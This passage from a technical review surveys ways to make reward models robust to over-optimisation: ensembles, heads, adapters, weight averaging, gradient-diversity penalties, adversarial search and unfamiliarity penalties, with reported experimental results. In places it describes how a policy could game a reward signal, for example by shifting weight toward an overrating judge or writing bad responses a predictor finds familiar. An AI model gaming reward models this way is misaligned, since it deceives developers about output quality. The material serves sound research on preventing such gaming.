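Mixing model families takes little effort but can also bring little benefit. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) compared the ratings of six small judges from four families with human ratings. Across ten combinations of dataset and rating scale, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.78. By the earlier formula, the six count as 1.23 independent judges. A selected pool of three had a correlation of 0.71 and counts as 1.24, so the larger pool was no more diverse by this measure. Noise in the human ratings inflates both correlations. The selected three, two of which came from the same family, also did better than a trio from three different families. Adding copies of the same models with different prompts made the results worse.

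### Learned weights

JudgeMoE is a small network that uses each judge's probabilities for the possible marks to compute a weight for that judge on each response. It then takes a weighted geometric mean of the probabilities. The result had an average rank correlation of 0.383 with human ratings, compared with 0.304 for equal weights and 0.341 for the best single judge. The difference between JudgeMoE and the best single judge was not statistically significant on the original ten combinations.

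A geometric mean is sensitive to a single dissenting judge, much like a minimum. If one judge gives a mark almost no probability, the combined probability of that mark is low too, unless the judge has very little weight. This is harmful when the dissenting judge is bad at the task. On translations marked from 1 to 5, the method's correlation with human ratings was 0.04 with all six judges and 0.16 after Liu, James and colleagues kept only the best two and retrained the weights. Members therefore have to be competent as well as different, or their low scores will mostly fall on the wrong responses.

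The main experiments measure agreement with people on fixed responses and don't optimise anything against the combined score. Under optimisation, the weighting network would be another learned component with its own errors. A policy could gain by writing responses that shift the weight towards a judge that already scores them too highly, whereas the adversary behind the soft minimum always shifts weight towards the lowest score.

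### Heads, adapters and averaged weights

The ensemble that needs the least compute gives one encoder several output heads, each of which computes its score as $r_i = \phi_i^\top e(x,y)$ from the same representation $e$. If the encoder is frozen, the heads tend to end up alike, because the Bradley–Terry loss is convex in $\phi_i$ and training moves heads with different starting weights towards the same solution. Their random initial differences persist only in directions of $e$ that no training pair covers. Disagreement would be most useful in those directions, but tens of thousands of comparisons will usually cover every direction of a representation with a few thousand dimensions.

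Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, trained three reward heads jointly with a shared encoder and used the lowest of the three scores. They compared this with a single reward model and the minimum of three separate ones. The reward models and the policy had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model used to score the policies had 6.7 billion. Over 15 epochs of PPO, with three seeds per method, the policy trained on the single model over-optimised. Policies trained against the three heads and the three separate models reached similar gold scores, although each separate model was trained for three epochs and the shared model for only one.

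This is good evidence that heads can replace members that share a pretrained network and differ only in fine-tuning, but not that they can replace members with separate pretraining. If two responses have the same representation $e$, every head gives them the same score, however much they differ in quality. Each head also uses the same vector $\phi_i$ for every response, so a change in $e$ that raises all the heads' scores on one response raises them on every other. Ahmed and colleagues cite Gleave and Irving's finding that, on summaries, disagreement among heads on a shared network was only weakly related to the model's error.

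Low-rank adapters let members differ inside the network. The pretrained weight matrix $W$ stays fixed, and member $i$ uses $W + B_iA_i$, where $B_i$ and $A_i$ are thin matrices. For a $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix and rank 8, the adapter has 65,536 weights, or 0.4% of the original 16.8 million. Each adapter produces its own score, so we can take the minimum across them. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai and colleagues, 2024) proposes ensembles of this kind with an added incentive for diversity. Such an incentive should compare the products $B_iA_i$ or the scores rather than the separate factors, because multiplying $B_i$ on the right by an invertible matrix and $A_i$ on the left by its inverse changes both factors without changing their product or any score.

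Weight averaging goes further and merges the members into one network. This is the approach of *WARM* (Ramé and colleagues, 2024), whose name stands for weight-averaged reward models. Let $w_1,\dots,w_k$ be the members' weights and $\bar w$ their average. Expanding each member's score around $\bar w$ gives

$$\frac1k\sum_i r(w_i) = r(\bar w) + \nabla r(\bar w)\cdot\frac1k\sum_i (w_i-\bar w) + \text{second-order terms}.$$

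The middle term is zero, so when the members are close together, the merged network approximates their mean score in one pass. But it doesn't produce separate scores, so a developer who wants to take a minimum or measure disagreement has to keep the original members and run them too.

Weight averaging also rules out separately pretrained members, because their hidden units don't correspond. For example, a network that computes $z$ as $\mathrm{relu}(z)-\mathrm{relu}(-z)$ has one unit with input and output weights of 1 and another with both weights equal to −1. Swapping the two units doesn't change the output, but averaging the original network's weights with the swapped network's sets every weight to zero, so the merged network always returns 0.

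### Making the gradients disagree

A method from offline reinforcement learning, which trains an agent such as a simulated robot entirely from recordings, makes ensemble members differ on purpose. A Q-network, which estimates the total future reward of taking action $a$ in a given state, plays the role of the reward model, and the policy is trained to maximise its estimate. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) uses the minimum of $N$ Q-networks. This worked well, but some tasks needed up to 500 networks.

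Adding members is an inefficient way to make an ensemble more conservative. If the members' scores for an action are independent Gaussians with the same mean and standard deviation $\sigma$, their minimum is on average $2.25\sigma$ below the mean for 50 members and $3.04\sigma$ below it for 500, so ten times as many members widen the gap by only 35%. If $\sigma$ is close to zero, the minimum stays close to the mean for any practical number of members.

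An and colleagues trace the problem to the members' gradients. Suppose that all members agree on a recorded action $a$, and let $g_j$ be member $j$'s gradient there, scaled to length 1. After a small step $t$ in direction $d$, member $j$'s score has changed by about $t\,d\cdot g_j$, so the variance across members is

$$t^2\, d^\top \mathrm{Var}(g_j)\, d.$$

If every pair of gradients has a cosine similarity of at least $1-\epsilon$, the variances in the members' score changes after a step of length $t$, summed over all perpendicular directions, are at most $\epsilon t^2(N-1)/N$. For ten members and a similarity of 0.98, the standard deviation after a unit step is at most about 0.13, while each score rises by about 1 along the common direction. The minimum score therefore rises almost as fast as any single member's score.

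Their remedy adds the average cosine similarity between members' gradients to the training loss. This is equivalent to shrinking the length of the average gradient $\bar g$, because

$$|\bar g|^2 = \frac1N + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i\ne j} g_i\cdot g_j.$$

If $\bar g$ reaches zero, the earlier hull condition holds, so no small step away from the recorded action raises the minimum to first order.

The table shows results for a hopping robot, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert.

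| Source of the recordings | Large ensemble, no penalty | 50 networks, no penalty | 50 networks with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre policy | 100.3 (500 networks) | 7.3 | 101.6 |
| Expert policy | 110.3 (500) | 2.3 | 110.1 |
| Both policies | 110.1 (200) | 46.9 | 110.7 |
| Mediocre policy's training history | 101.8 (200) | 100.9 | 101.0 |

The first three rows show a large effect. The penalty was unnecessary on the last dataset, where five or fewer networks would have been enough. On the other two simulated robots, 10 networks with the penalty did about as well as 10 to 100 without it.

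If the penalty is too strong, the policy struggles to improve on recorded actions even when better ones are available. Raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 5 cut the score on the training-history data from 101.0 to 20.6. Ensemble members should disagree about actions outside the data, but disagreement about recorded actions is harmful. When An and colleagues rewarded disagreement about the scores themselves, on recordings of an expert walking robot, the members came to disagree about recorded actions too, and the policy failed.

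For reward models, the obvious analogue would penalise members for having similar gradients with respect to $e$. When the members are heads on one encoder, these gradients are just the vectors $\phi_i$. But the heads must still agree on the training comparisons, and the representation has far more directions than there are heads. Even if five heads had perpendicular vectors, many directions would still raise all five scores. Developers also can't simply use a much larger ensemble, since 500 copies of a 7-billion-parameter model would take up 7 terabytes.

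### Members that learn from each other

Q-networks have no outside labels for long-term value, so they learn from a target that adds the immediate reward to an estimate of future rewards. In the method above, every network gets the same target, based on the ensemble's minimum. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, show that sharing a pessimistic target can make the final estimate optimistic.

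Their analysis covers very wide networks and uses the mean minus the standard deviation. Let $u_i$ be the vector of deviations that member $i$'s random starting weights leave in its predictions, and let the matrix $B$ describe how training passes estimates back from later actions to earlier ones. The amounts subtracted are

$$\text{separate targets: } \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(Bu_i)^2\big]}, \qquad \text{shared target: } B\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[u_i^2\big]},$$

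with squares and roots taken entry by entry. The expression for separate targets can't be negative. The one for a shared target can, because $B$ may have negative entries. If a row of $B$ is $(1, -0.8)$ and the standard deviations are 0.5 and 1, the penalty is $0.5 - 0.8 = -0.3$, which is a bonus for uncertainty. In 1,000 simulations with linear models, 221 produced such a bonus somewhere.

Ensembles with a shared target failed completely, with both 4 and 64 members, on tasks where a simulated four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze. With separate targets, an ensemble of 64 scored 72.6 on one of the large mazes and an ensemble of 4 scored 46.8, while the best earlier method scored 39.6. On simpler walking and hopping tasks, the minimum with a shared target did well with 4 members but got clearly worse with 64 on 7 of 12 datasets. An and colleagues had tuned the number of members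 for each robot, which may be why they saw a benefit from large ensembles.

Ghasemipour and colleagues also tested ensembles that need less compute. An ensemble of 64 heads on one shared network trained at 88% of the speed of a single network, while 64 separate networks trained at 11%. But in the mazes, the heads failed under most settings. Reward models learn from outside labels, so they avoid the problem with shared targets unless developers retrain them on labels from their own ensemble. The heads' failure is more relevant to reward models because it suggests that Ahmed and colleagues' success may not extend to harder tasks.

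### Searching for disagreement

Developers can also use disagreement between reward models to find and correct flaws in them before training a policy. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues search for responses that one reward model scores high and another scores low, then retrain on them. Conservative objective models are trained in a similar way to correct the scores of overrated designs.

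The adversarial search relies on strong disagreement between reward models being a sign of poor quality. To test this, the researchers trained two reward models with different seeds on labels from a gold model. Among responses from the search, disagreement correlated at −0.70 with the gold score, so it accounted for about half of the variation in quality. Among ordinary responses, where disagreement was low, it gave little indication of quality. The researchers conclude that penalising disagreement throughout policy training may add noise. This fits Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that the minimum did slightly worse than the mean under mild selection.

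Disagreement between members reflects only their individual errors, so searching for it can't target the errors they share. Retraining may make an ensemble more accurate but also make it look less diverse. Suppose the shared and individual errors each have variance 0.5, and retraining halves the individual variance. The error variance of a five-member mean falls from 0.6 to 0.55, but the correlation between members' errors rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and the effective number of members falls from 1.67 to 1.36. Finding shared errors requires outside labels, for instance from people who check responses that all members score highly.

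### Pessimism without an ensemble

A single reward model can be cautious if something else indicates when its score is unreliable. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use unfamiliarity. They take the internal representation $T(x,y)$ at some layer of a frozen reward model and train a small network $P$ to predict it on ordinary responses from the policy. Best-of-n then selects by

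$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\|P(x,y)-T(x,y)\|^2.$$

The prediction error tends to be large on responses unlike those $P$ has seen. Exploration methods use this error as a novelty bonus, whereas here it is a penalty.

The theorem covers a linear model with Gaussian features. Quality depends on some features, and the reward model's error depends only on the others, which are missing from the predictor's training data. The proof assumes that the two groups of features vary independently. If the error's standard deviation is $s$ times that of quality, best-of-n without the penalty obtains a fraction $1/\sqrt{1+s^2}$ of the quality that a perfect reward model would select, or 71% at $s=1$. The shortfall relative to the perfect reward model grows like $\sqrt{\log n}$. With the penalty, it stays below a constant, so it becomes negligible relative to the best attainable quality as $n$ grows.

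However, the constant can be very large. With $s=1$ and 100 unfamiliar features of equal variance, it is about 10 standard deviations of quality, and the shortfall of best-of-n reaches that size only beyond $10^{250}$ candidates. In this example, the smallest penalty weight for which the proof holds lowers the correlation between score and quality from 0.71 to 0.63, so the penalty would do harm at ordinary $n$. The experiments also differ from the theory because $P$ is trained on the policy's own responses, which may already contain the unfamiliar features.

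The experimental results are much better than this suggests. A 3-billion-parameter policy produced up to 512 responses per problem. $P$ was given only responses to school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The table gives the highest accuracy at any $n$, then the accuracy at $n=512$, both in per cent.

| | Reward model | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3 / 71.5 | 81.3 / 80.3 | 82.6 / 81.1 |
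| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5 / 8.5 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 12.3 / 10.1 |
| Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3 / 1.7 | 22.9 / 22.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, but the reward model contributed little. Choosing the most familiar response, without any reward model, worked almost as well on GSM8K and better on the other two sets. Part of the benefit may come from formatting. In one example, the response the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. Using the reward model's features to measure familiarity does seem to matter, since predicting the output of a random network instead gave at most 74.9% at $n=512$, compared with 81.0%.

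Unlike disagreement, unfamiliarity can flag a response that every member of an ensemble would overrate, but penalising it can also mean rejecting a good answer for being unusual. These experiments stop at about 5.2 nats of selection, and a policy in training might learn to write bad responses that $P$ predicts well. Some shared errors involve no unfamiliar responses. For example, the dialogue policies of Eisenstein and colleagues overused lists, but each reply with a list could look ordinary, so a penalty on single responses would miss the overuse.
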